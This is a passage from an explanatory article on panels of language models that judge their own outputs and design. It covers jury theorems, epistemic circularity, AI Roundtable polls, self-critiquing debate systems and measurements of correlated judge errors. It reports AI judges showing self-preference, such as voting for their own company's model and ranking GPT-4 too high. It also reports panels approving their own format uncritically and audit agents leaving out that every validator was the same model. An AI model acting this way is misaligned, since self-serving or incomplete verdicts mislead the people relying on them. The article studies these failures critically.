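# When panels of language models assess their own design and outputs

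## What an LLM panel is and what it means for one to judge itself

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can follow instructions to answer questions, write software and comment on writing, including text written by another model.

A model acts as a judge when it scores, ranks or approves an output. Developers began using models as judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic methods, which look for matching words, mark correct answers wrong over small differences such as the format of a date. An LLM panel is two or more models, called members, that answer or judge the same thing, with a rule for combining their outputs.

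Some people now also describe the panel to its own members and ask whether it is well built. This is self-referential evaluation, in which a judge evaluates itself, its outputs, or the system it belongs to.

### From one judge to several

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels. Most evaluations at the time relied on one large judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4. The team, at the company Cohere, instead tried three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model judged independently, and the team took the majority vote for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and the average for scores from 1 to 5.

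They then compared the verdicts with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). The panel scored 0.763 on one set of factual questions and 0.906 on a second, while GPT-4 scored 0.627 and 0.841. On a third set, the panel again beat GPT-4, but Haiku by itself did slightly better than the panel. Running all three small models cost about a seventh as much as running GPT-4.

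Some of GPT-4's deficit came down to wording. When the team told it not to overthink, its 0.627 rose to 0.725. They also saw signs of the bias they hoped to dilute, since GPT-4 placed another version of GPT-4 second in a ranking where human voters had put it fourth. (Self-preference is the name for a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants.)

Researchers would no longer choose those models as judges, but they still use the method. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) required over 10,000 gradings of diagnoses made by ten models, far more than its medical experts could supply. Three newer models graded the diagnoses without being told which system had written each one. The researchers compared the models' averaged scores with 300 scores from expert panels and found that they generally agreed well, though the models were consistently stricter.

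Panels can also use different voting rules. The committees in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accept a piece of database code only if every judge approves it. In that work, running the code also provides ground truth, meaning a correct answer determined independently of the panel.

### Karpathy's LLM Council

The design that most people now have in mind dates from November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put a small program called LLM Council on the code-sharing site GitHub. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description of it as a way to consult a group of models instead of a single favourite. He had written it over a weekend, largely with AI assistants, to use while he read a book.

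The program first sends the user's question to every member separately, so no member sees another's answer at this point. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing*, the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, from four competing companies.

The members then review one another's answers. The program replaces the names on the answers with labels such as Response A and Response B, and sends the whole set to each member, including that member's own answer, unmarked. Each member must describe what each answer does well and badly, then finish by ranking the answers from best to worst. The program uses these rankings to calculate each answer's average position.

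Finally one model, the chair, receives the question, the answers and the reviews, and writes the reply that the user reads. The chair can now see which model wrote each answer. Karpathy chose Gemini 3 as chair, though it was also a panel member. The chair does not have to follow the rankings, and no member reviews its reply, so the final reply depends heavily on one model regardless of how the panel voted. A later software package, also called *LLM Council*, keeps the same stages.

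Karpathy reported that the members were "surprisingly willing" to rank another model's answer above their own. When he used the program on book chapters, they kept ranking GPT-5.1 first and Claude last, but he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one reader's impression, not a measurement, but it is awkward for a panel that models from four companies agreed with one another and disagreed with the person they were supposed to help.

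### Answers, joint answers and designs

A panel might assess several things that are easy to confuse. In the ranking stage, each member assesses the output of individual members. The members could also assess the panel's joint output by checking whether the chair's reply is right. Or they could review the panel's design by asking whether it has the right members, stages and voting rule, which is a different kind of task from judging outputs.

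A single answer can be judged right or wrong by itself, but a design choice, such as whether members should see one another's answers before they vote, has to be judged by how the panel performs over many questions. The way to settle it is to run the panel both ways on questions with known answers. A member that judges the design from a description is in effect predicting the result of that experiment. The prediction may be good, since there is plenty of human writing about committees, juries and software to learn from. But it isn't based on observing the panel at work unless somebody supplies the records, and skill at ranking answers doesn't guarantee skill at predicting how a design will perform.

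### Why more judges might help

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical version of the hope behind panels. Suppose a group decides by majority between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

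Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. With three judges, the chance that all are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and the chance that exactly two are right is about 44%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine judges, it is right 90% of the time. By the same theorem, adding judges makes the majority less accurate if each judge is right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right 35% of the time with three judges and 27% with nine.

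Independence is the condition that matters most for panels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be dependent even when the voters don't influence each other. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but it doesn't remove common causes, such as a misleading witness they all heard or a way of thinking they share. Members of an LLM panel read the same prompt and have learned from overlapping text, so two models can make the same mistake even when separate first answers keep them from copying each other.

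In an invented example, each judge is again right 70% of the time, but one question in five is a trap that any given judge has only a 10% chance of getting right, against 85% on the rest. The majority of three judges is then right 76% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 80% of the time. A thousand judges would do no better than nine, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the trap questions. This is close to the general result of Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who called the independence premise "notoriously violated" and proved a more modest theorem in its place, that large groups remain fallible but do better than small ones.

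Judges have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than independent judges would. One way to measure the effect is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as the panel. In the invented example, the panel of nine judges is right 80% of the time and a panel of three independent judges would be right 78% of the time, so by accuracy alone the nine votes are equivalent to little more than three independent votes.

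Agreement inside a panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three model judges from different companies agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did. Yet even the judge that best matched the human ranking had a correlation with it of only 0.33. The judges did put the three experimental settings in the same order as the humans, but their consistency came from a pattern the models shared and did not show that they were accurate. This problem seems especially likely when a panel reviews its own design, because every member reads the same description of the panel and may well have learned the same arguments in favour of panels.

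### Asking a source about itself

Even if the members were independent and usually right, could the panel show that it is reliable by judging itself? The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought this kind of procedure ridiculous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that he compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, when he will say yes either way.

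William Alston gave the problem its modern name, epistemic circularity, in a 1986 paper. An argument for the reliability of a source is epistemically circular if the person making it has to rely on that source for at least one of the premises. The problem is how the person came to believe the premises, not the logic, since the conclusion is not one of the premises.

Most of the later debate concerns an example by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows, and notes that the reading matched the level in the tank. After many days she has a perfect record of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes it from self-verification, a more direct procedure in which one asks the source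 whether it can be trusted.

A developer who lets a panel grade its own answers to a thousand questions and then reports 95% accuracy is doing the same thing as Roxanne. Asking the panel whether its own architecture is sound is what Reid ridiculed.

Exactly what is wrong with this is still disputed. Titelbaum's diagnosis in *Tell Me You Love Me* applies best to panels. He argues that an inquiry can support a conclusion only if it could have counted against it. He imagines a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man, and orders him to tell convincing tales of his conquests, true ones if he has any and invented ones if not. The king learns nothing, even if every tale is true. Prompting a panel to explain the strengths of its design is much like giving the king's order.

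Alston held that a circular argument can justify its conclusion, provided the source really is reliable. He objected that the same is true of crystal balls, since if they work, their record, as read in the ball, will show it. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, stress a practical problem: such arguments cannot persuade anyone who has openly questioned whether the source is reliable, as anyone who commissions a design review in earnest has done.

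A reasonable objection to banning all circularity is that it could leave us knowing nothing, since we cannot check eyesight, memory and reasoning without using them. This is a real difficulty for philosophers but much less of one for panels, because users can compare a panel's verdicts with test results or human labels, just as Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick.

For that reason *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) seems to go too far in arguing that any scheme in which models judge models is circular by construction, and that calibrating the judge cannot fix this. Calibration against outside labels brings in a second source. If Barnett is right, trusting an unchecked source is a mistake on any subject, and asking a source about itself is not uniquely bad. A panel with a good measured record of judging other people's designs would then deserve some weight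 when it judges its own design, unless it is more lenient with itself.

### Reporting a fault and certifying soundness

A panel's review of itself can still be useful when its claims can be checked. Suppose a member reports that the program shows the models' names to the chair, which undoes the anonymity of the ranking stage. Anyone can check this by reading the code, and once they have, it no longer matters that the report came from an interested party.

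Some reported faults are harder to check. For example, "the members may share blind spots" is true of almost any panel, and finding out how much it matters takes an experiment. If a model lists five weaknesses whenever it is asked for some, the list alone is not evidence of a fault, though each item can still be checked.

A report of no fault gives readers nothing to inspect, so its value depends on how often the reviewer catches faults that exist. Suppose half of all panel designs have a serious flaw, and a reviewer catches 90% of the flawed designs but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If this reviewer reports no fault, the chance of a flaw drops from 50% to 10%. If it caught only 30% of the flawed designs, the chance would drop to 44%, and the report would hardly be useful. If it flagged flawed and sound designs equally often, the chance would stay at 50%.

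Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same two rates in a formal test to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, even though the judge makes mistakes. They first run the judge on a small set of outputs that people have labelled, to estimate how often it flags bad outputs and how often it flags good ones. They use these estimates to correct its verdicts on a much larger unlabelled set. If the limit is 25% and the judge has the same 90% and 10% rates as the reviewer above, a model exactly at the limit would have 30% of its outputs flagged, so the flagged share must be below 30%. They then lower this threshold somewhat, because the two rates are estimates.

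The method needs external labels and many items of the kind being judged. Outputs are plentiful, but applying the method to a design review would require a large collection of panel designs with known faults, and a panel reviewing its own design has only one to examine.

How much weight a panel's verdict on itself deserves depends on facts that people have to measure. When a panel is shown its own design, are the faults it reports real, and does it miss others? How many separate opinions do its members provide, and do they favour their own work? Discussion might correct errors, or it might suppress a good idea that only one member had. When people know why a system failed, can a model find the cause? What happens to a test score when the judge is part of the system being tested? How closely do the models' reviews agree with reviews of the same work by people who did not build the system and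 whose verdict its makers do not control?

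## Panels asked to assess their own design

Most public examples of panels voting on themselves come from one website, the AI Roundtable. Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, built it in early 2026. Visitors type in a question, choose the models and usually list the possible answers. Some visitors have asked the models about the AI Roundtable itself.

Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* describes the site's two formats. In a poll, each model votes and gives its reasons once, without seeing the other answers. A debate starts the same way, but if the models disagree, each then sees the others' names, votes and reasons and may change its vote. After the voting, another model writes a summary.

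### A unanimous yes

In Opper's poll *Is the AI Roundtable a good idea?*, a visitor put that question to six models from six different companies. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all voted yes.

Their reasons were nearly identical. Every member praised the variety of perspectives that several models bring. Four wrote that a panel helps to expose "blind spots", and the other two wrote that it reduces the biases of individual models. Four compared it to peer review. The drawbacks they mentioned were mild, such as inefficiency and the risk of vague discussion. None mentioned that six models trained on much the same text might make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 described agreement among "multiple independent models" as stronger evidence than one model's answer, but did not address whether the models were independent.

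Another Opper poll, also titled *Is the AI Roundtable a good idea?*, replaced GPT-5.2 and GLM 5 with GPT-5.4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The vote was again 6 to 0. This time Claude mentioned that models might follow one another or share biases, but it still voted yes. Sonar Pro's yes was counted, although it seems to have answered a different question, since it praised meetings where people from finance, healthcare and public administration discuss AI.

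The same six models also voted unanimously for the format in Opper's *Should I use AI Roundtable?* and *Makes the AI roundtable better or worse decisions than one AI model*. The second question asked for "better" or "worse" but allowed only yes or no. All six answered yes and explained that they meant better. Kimi K2.5 added that tests had shown that panels are more accurate than even their best member. This isn't always true. Claude 3 Haiku alone slightly outscored the panel on one of Verga and colleagues' question sets, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* that copies of one model that debate each other often do worse on hard tests than a single model working alone.

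In another session, a user asked whether to use the Roundtable for help with decisions, and the same six models voted yes again, according to Opper's record. Sonar Pro, which can search the web, cited search results for the claim that AI roundtables "bring multiple perspectives together" and "can improve decision quality". GPT-5.4 had used exactly those words when it voted for the Roundtable in the earlier poll, so Sonar Pro seems to have cited the panel's own approval as outside evidence.

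According to Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* (2026), 36% of the site's 31,960 finished sessions had ended in a unanimous vote by 19 November 2026. Sessions about the Roundtable itself seem to be unanimous more often, but many of them used nearly the same question and the same models, so they shouldn't count as separate tests.

It is also unclear how much the members knew about the design they were judging. Wunderlich writes that models in a poll don't know that they are part of a roundtable. Yet in the first of these polls Grok praised the Roundtable for requiring "attribution of influences", a detail it probably didn't guess. In Opper's *How does this work?*, also a poll, Gemini 3.5 Flash described a field in its reply for attributing influences. The requests therefore seem to include some information about the format. Even so, the members were voting on the idea of a panel more than reviewing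 this design. Their reasons would fit almost any panel, and none of them discussed how this one counts votes or what its summary leaves out.

### What six yes votes are worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose half of all panel designs are good and half are bad. When asked whether a design is good, each model answers yes 95% of the time if it is good and 90% of the time if it is bad.

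If six models vote independently, all six will approve a good design 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power) and a bad design 53% of the time. A unanimously approved design therefore has about a 58% chance of being good (74 / (74 + 53)), up from 50% before the vote.

Now suppose the six models always vote the same way. Their six votes carry no more information than one, and good designs outnumber bad ones by only 95 to 90, which gives a chance of about 51%. Real panels presumably fall in between. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes on the questions he tested.

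Correlation is only part of the problem. The panel's members approve nearly every design, so even six independent yes votes raise the chance that a design is good to only 58%, and it would take 41 to reach 90%. If each model approved only half of the bad designs, six independent yes votes would raise the chance to 98%, and six perfectly correlated votes would raise it to 66%.

When models approve designs this readily, a single objection deserves more attention than the approvals. In the original example, each model rejects 5% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. If the six models vote independently and exactly one rejects a design, the chance that the design is good falls to 40%, even though the panel has approved it 5 to 1.

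The Opper sessions don't show the real rates, but visitors to the site have tried different wordings, and the results give some indication of how readily the models approve.

### When the question changes

The models sometimes vote no. In Opper's *Is this roundtable website stupid?*, all three models did. When a visitor asked whether Opper itself was good or bad, Opper's record shows a vote of 4 to 2 in its favour. GPT-5.4 voted against because it had too little information to call a company good. Grok 4.1 Fast voted against because it associated Opper with attempts to get around models' safety rules, but gave no evidence of a connection.

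Another visitor submitted the text of the site's blank form without a question. Some panel members defended multi-model debate anyway, according to another member's comments in Opper's record, while Grok voted no because there was nothing to say yes to. A vote can also contradict the reasons given for it. In Opper's *Does AI round table not just give the average of all bad*, Grok 4.3 cast the only vote against the format but then argued that the format produces superior results.

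Models show signs of self-interest when they have to choose among themselves. In Opper's *Which AI is the most correct in this Roundtable?*, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4 each voted for their own company's model in both rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted first for GPT and then for Claude. One session with four models is limited evidence, but a panel's good opinion of panels could be partly due to who is on them.

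Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though, because a panel has also voted against its own format. In Opper's *Is the AI Roundtable a truly sensible way to decide on anything?*, the members were the same six models that had called the Roundtable a good idea in the second poll. Five voted no in the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted yes, comparing the format to peer review, but then changed its vote, so the final result was 6 to 0 against.

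The two verdicts don't contradict each other. Several members wrote that the Roundtable is useful for exploring a question but shouldn't have the last word, since models don't bear the consequences of a mistake. But the members' arguments changed between the two questions. When asked whether the Roundtable was a good idea, only Claude mentioned that the models might share biases, in its closing caveat. This time it was one of the main objections, and several members blamed overlapping training data. The members could have made this argument both times, and the wording of the question seems to have determined whether they did. A person could probably get a panel to approve of itself or condemn itself by changing how the question is worded.

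Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that any answer from the panel would be "self-referentially compromised", because a yes would be self-serving and a no would undermine the process that produced it. This seems too pessimistic about a negative answer, since people can investigate for themselves whether the models share training data.

### Guessing at its own accuracy

These six models also had to estimate how often discussions like theirs are right. In Opper's *How accurate are these round table discussions?*, they could choose from five ranges. Three members chose 41–60% and three chose 61–80%, and nobody changed position in the second round. (The page nevertheless reports a majority for the lower range.)

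None of the models had any data about the Roundtable. Grok put the accuracy of AI debates at 50–70% without naming a study. Gemini referred in general terms to research at MIT and Tsinghua, and Sonar Pro relied on studies of human discussion groups. Kimi pointed out that 41–60% would be barely better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Claude said that they were "mostly reasoning from intuition rather than data".

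They could hardly have done better, because Opper doesn't record correct answers. It publishes a "win rate" for each model, which is the share of sessions in which the model's final vote matched the panel's choice. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest, at 89.4%, but a model that always sided with a mistaken majority would have a win rate of 100%.

Panel members do better when the relevant facts are in their prompts. In Opper's *Are you all really talking with each other in this debate?*, four models explained that they first answer alone and then receive one another's answers as text, with no live conversation. This matches Wunderlich's description. Claude Opus 4.7 called the members' agreement "good evidence" that their answer was accurate, but the other models' answers in its prompt were better evidence. Models can't learn from their prompts how often past panels were right.

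The Roundtable grew out of a test that had a correct answer. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In a single run, 42 of the 53 models said to walk, most of them citing the short distance. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said to drive.

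Putting the models on a panel didn't help. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models voted to walk. Newer models may well no longer make this mistake, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers correctly in a later one-model session of the same title. Wunderlich also writes that agreement among five leading models is "a stronger signal than any single answer", but in his own test, any five of the models that said to walk, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have agreed unanimously on the wrong answer.

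### Agreeing that agreement is dangerous

Models can describe this problem in general terms. In Opper's *Does asking a group of AIs often produce stronger consensus on questions*, a visitor asked whether groups of AIs create an illusion of unanimity on questions that divide people, and all six panel members said yes.

In Opper's *I recently asked ai instances for any questions that they would like*, another visitor asked how a panel could protect unusual opinions and keep shared biases from passing as agreement. The members were Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They proposed much the same protocol, in which members answer alone before they see anything else, someone has to attack the emerging view, the final report keeps minority opinions, and an easy consensus counts as a warning.

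Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, "We agreed almost completely on the topic of why agreement is dangerous." It called this the failure the members had been describing, since models that have read the same things about group decisions will propose the same remedies. It also noted that no member had asked whether more dissent always helps. A model told to object may produce objections that are only noise.

GLM 5.2 was less worried and thought the agreement was genuine because the problem is real and well known. This is a fair point, as six independent experts would probably recommend separate first answers too. Agreement on good advice looks the same whether the members worked it out separately or all learned it from the same books. Claude was right that the consensus was weak evidence for the protocol, but it isn't evidence against it.

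A panel can describe a failure correctly and still commit it, because describing it takes only general knowledge of how groups go wrong. To avoid it, the members would need to know which of their shared beliefs about the question at hand is false. They can't learn this from a general warning, just as someone can't learn their weight from being told that their bathroom scale may be faulty. If the members look for the false belief by thinking harder, they will be using the same habits of thought that led them to it.

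Grok 4.3's response identified part of the problem. It required outside models as critics because panel members can't detect the assumptions they all share. But an outside model was probably trained on much of the same text, so it may share those assumptions too. GPT-5.5's response also allowed for outside people, which seems more promising. Test results would be better still where they exist.

Members also have little power over their panel. A member can write that a consensus looks suspicious, but it can't bring in a new reviewer or stop the program from counting its vote. Opper published Claude's objection in a session it labels "All 6 models agreed".

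Something similar happened in the debate about deciding, where Gemini gave up the only dissenting vote. One reason it gave for joining the majority was that models are prone to "systemic groupthink disguised as debate". It also accepted a reasonable distinction between advising and deciding, so the change may have been an improvement.

People who build panels can also read too much into agreement. amiable-dev's *LLM Council Core* (2025) is a software package derived from Karpathy's program. It can check each session for signs of bias, such as higher scores for longer answers, but its documentation warns that with four or five models these checks will detect only extreme cases. The documentation also tells users to have "high confidence" in the chair's answer when the members' rankings agree strongly. That agreement comes from the same small number of models, and a shared bias would produce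 it just as well as a correct answer would.

### A debate system on trial

For a 2026 preprint, Rajeev Kesana built a system in which four leading models debate, and had the system judge whether it deserved to be called truth-seeking. According to the abstract, he ran the experiment twelve times over three days, changing the style of debate and the pressure on the models to disagree. Four findings held in every condition. The table lists each finding with a way to check it without relying on the system's own verdict.

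| Finding | Outside check |
|---|---|
| Without calibration against known answers, the system's confidence scores are unjustified | Look for any calibration in the code, then see whether answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time |
| Rewarding the models for agreeing turns their shared biases into false confidence | Run the system with and without the reward on questions with known answers, and compare its confidence when it is wrong |
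| Precise numbers after a shallow analysis misrepresent what the system knows | Ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the scores vary by more than their decimals suggest |
| Models stop arguing about findings that the system gives them as already established | Compare debates with and without the supplied findings |

The finding about calibration is the most secure, because it follows almost directly from how the system works. If nobody has compared the scores with correct answers, there are no grounds for trusting them. The scores may still be accurate, but only that comparison can show whether they are. The criticism also applies to other panels. In amiable-dev's package, for example, a verdict of "approved" comes with a confidence score that depends on how far the members agree.

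The finding that rewarding agreement causes false confidence is plausible, but the debates that produced it can't confirm it. Confidence is false only if the answer is wrong, and there is no answer key for whether a system deserves to be called truth-seeking, which is the question they debated.

Unlike the other three, Kesana's observation about supplied findings is one a reader can check from transcripts without knowing any correct answers. He presents it as a kind of memory, which could help keep a long debate from going in circles. It also raises a doubt about the other three. If models don't reopen conclusions they receive as established, and later runs received earlier conclusions that way, those conclusions would survive whether or not they were true.

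A bigger difficulty is that there is nothing to compare the verdict with. A debate system that was right 95% of the time might have criticised itself in the same words, particularly if pressed to be adversarial. It would help to know how these four models judge a system with a good measured record and one with a bad one.

Kesana draws on the self-criticism to list 24 ways in which such systems fail, suggest a new architecture and make eleven predictions that experiments could refute. He also proposes an "Epistemic Drift Law", which states that corrections don't last in any system that uses transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) unless something enforces them. Twelve runs with four models are weak evidence for a law about all such systems. The predictions are more useful because other people can test them on other systems.

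### Faults that people could check

Two engineers have described reviews that led to practical changes. In both, models looked for faults in a system made of models or in its results, as a panel assessing itself would, although no panel voted on itself.

nightowlcoder, in *I Asked 3 AIs to Roast My AI Design*, had written a 12-page plan for QL Crew, a team of AI agents that would develop software together. Some agents had the job of objecting to the others' work. The engineer sent the plan to Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to be as critical as possible.

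GPT-5.2 noticed that the plan relied on a function that didn't exist. It also objected to an instruction telling one agent to always find something wrong, however minor, because this would flood the user with pointless concerns. Gemini suggested a relaxed mode for prototypes, in which the objecting agents would object less.

The engineer revised the plan and asked for another round of criticism, this time including Grok 3. Gemini pointed out that the security agent was switched off in prototype mode. An agent could therefore change the login code, and even write passwords into it, without security review. The engineer agreed that this was a bug and revised the plan so that any change to login code would activate the security agent.

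This was a good catch, which anyone can confirm by following the rules in the plan, but the bug seems to have come from Gemini's own suggestion in the first round. Reviewers can introduce faults as well as find them, and a list of the faults they found won't show which ones they introduced. The plan grew from 12 pages to 41. The engineer calls the additions fixes, not bloat, though Gemini had already criticized the second version for needing 15 agents and more than 20 model calls for a single task. Nobody had yet shown that the longer plan would produce better software.

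In the other case, the flaw was in the review process itself. source·shift's *We Ran a 3-Source Bug Hunt* describes an audit of the code behind an online service. Claude Opus read the code closely, five agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet searched it in parallel, and OpenAI's Codex did a separate review. Together they reported 72 problems, which sorting reduced to 44. Four more Sonnet agents, the validators, then checked the disputed ones. They agreed on every one, and changed the ratings of all five of the most urgent bugs.

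The engineer was about to act on this result, but first asked Claude, "maybe your evaluation was also wrong?" It became clear only after this question that all the validators were the same model, and that most of the reports they were checking had come from the same family. The list of models showed this, but the agents had not mentioned it in their reports.

Some of the validators' work was correct anyway. A Sonnet agent had reported that an outdated component was still running. It had read the lines that define the component, but not the code, more than 700 lines later, that starts it only when a certain setting is on. The validators caught the mistake, and anyone can verify their correction by opening the file, so it doesn't matter here which model did the checking.

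The other downgrades were about how serious a bug was, which nobody could settle by checking the code. The engineer decided that the validators' agreement wasn't enough for these and passed them to people. Problems that all three audits had found and that were easy to confirm in the code went ahead for fixing.

That seems a sensible way to use such a review, though the engineer never showed that the downgrades were wrong. Nobody repeated the check with validators from other companies. The post also misapplies the main number from the research it cites on disagreement among judges. A diagram gives 0.04 as the agreement score for judges of the same family, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure comes from a study by Wajid Nasser whose nine judges included models from several companies. Those judges hardly agreed, whereas the worry about the four Sonnets was that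 they agreed too easily.

The best reason to ask models to review a panel is that they can find faults like a missing function, an unguarded login file or four identical validators, which are worth knowing about whoever points them out. Asking for faults directly probably helps. nightowlcoder found that models tend to agree when asked "What do you think?" but give useful answers when asked to tear the plan apart. This fits the Opper sessions, where models gave friendly answers to friendly questions.

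The quality of the lists is harder to judge. Both engineers were reporting on their own projects, and neither counted the faults the models missed. Neither compared the models with a human reviewer, or with a single model given the same total time. The Opper sessions are mostly single runs with wording chosen by visitors, and Kesana's twelve runs all concerned one system. None of these cases included a design already known to be sound or unsound, so we can't estimate from them how often a panel would approve a bad one.

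Some panels already assess their own design. *Council System Specification*, the rulebook of one project, requires the council to rule on any amendment to itself. This is an easy way to collect objections before a change. Its value as a test that amendments must pass depends on how often the council would reject a bad one, which the project could measure before relying on the council's rulings.

source·shift suggests one way to start, which is to slip five invented bugs into the pile of reports and count how many the validators accept. Something similar would work for designs. A developer could take a panel with a good record on questions with known answers and damage it in some specific way, for instance by letting members see one another's first answers. If its accuracy drops, the developer could show both designs to the panel in random order, without the results, and ask which is better.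 After a few dozen different kinds of damage, it would be clear whether the panel's opinion was any better than a coin toss.

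## How independent nine judges from seven model families are

Six models voted for the AI Roundtable, and how much weight their votes deserve depends on how often such models make the same mistakes. Kohli, a researcher at Apple, measured this in May 2026 for nine judges from seven model families. Two were from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), two from Meta (Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout), and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

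The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets of language-inference problems. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two observations. Earlier researchers had collected answers from 100 people for every question, and Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, a test with an answer key that marks the better one in each pair.

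### From shared errors to a number of votes

For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every question it got wrong and a 0 for every question it got right. This list of 1,000 digits is the judge's error vector. He then compared the judges two at a time with the phi correlation, which is 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions:

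φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of questions that each judge gets wrong, and p₁₂ is the share that both get wrong. Suppose two judges each miss 30 questions out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would miss about 9 in common. If they miss 17 in common, φ is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.38. That is close to the average of 0.391 that Kohli found on MNLI across all 36 pairs of judges.

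The step from correlation to votes comes from survey statistics, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of their errors by k. If every pair of judges has correlation φ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the panel is equivalent to a smaller number of independent judges:

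n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the result approaches 1/φ, about 2.6, as k grows. Five of the judges already provide 1.96 votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22.

This number describes how well errors cancel out, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. In the invented example with trap questions, φ is 0.43 and the formula counts the nine judges as about two votes, but they were as accurate as a little more than three.

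### The panel against its best member

The table shows how the panel's majority vote did on each set of questions. To predict how independent judges would have done on the language-inference sets, Kohli sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. He measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake at each level, then simulated thousands of votes in which the judges made mistakes at those rates but independently of one another.

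| Question set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 6.8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. It also did worse than its best member on every dataset except MNLI, where it did better by two questions in a thousand.

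All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such questions. The panel was still more accurate when it was unanimous, with 90.9% of those questions right compared with 63.1% of the others.

A panel can lose to one of its own members when their skills differ. Condorcet's theorem, which shows that more voters help, assumes voters of similar skill. Take three independent judges, two of them right 70% of the time and one right 90% of the time. Their majority is right 87% of the time, which beats the average member (77%) but not the best, because the two weaker judges can outvote the stronger one. Correlated errors make this worse because the members correct each other less. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel beat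 that average by more than four points.

Other studies also find that panels often fail to beat their best member. In Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), three-model panels beat their strongest member in only 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of cases on the three benchmarks tested. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the correct answer was often outvoted.

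That 98.4% probably overstates the group's ability, because with 15 models choosing from a short list, one of them may be right by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that in a set of hard science questions, there were almost none that every model got wrong in multiple-choice form. When the models had to write their own answers to the same material, there were some questions that none of them got right. Voting can't fix that, because it only chooses among the answers the models gave.

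A panel still protects against a bad choice of judge, though it requires running nine models. Finding out which judge is best takes an answer key, and the best judge on one set of questions may not be the best on the next. Someone who picked a judge at random from Kohli's panel could have ended up with GPT-4o-mini, which was right on only 64.4% of the MNLI questions.

### Attempts to get more from the same judges

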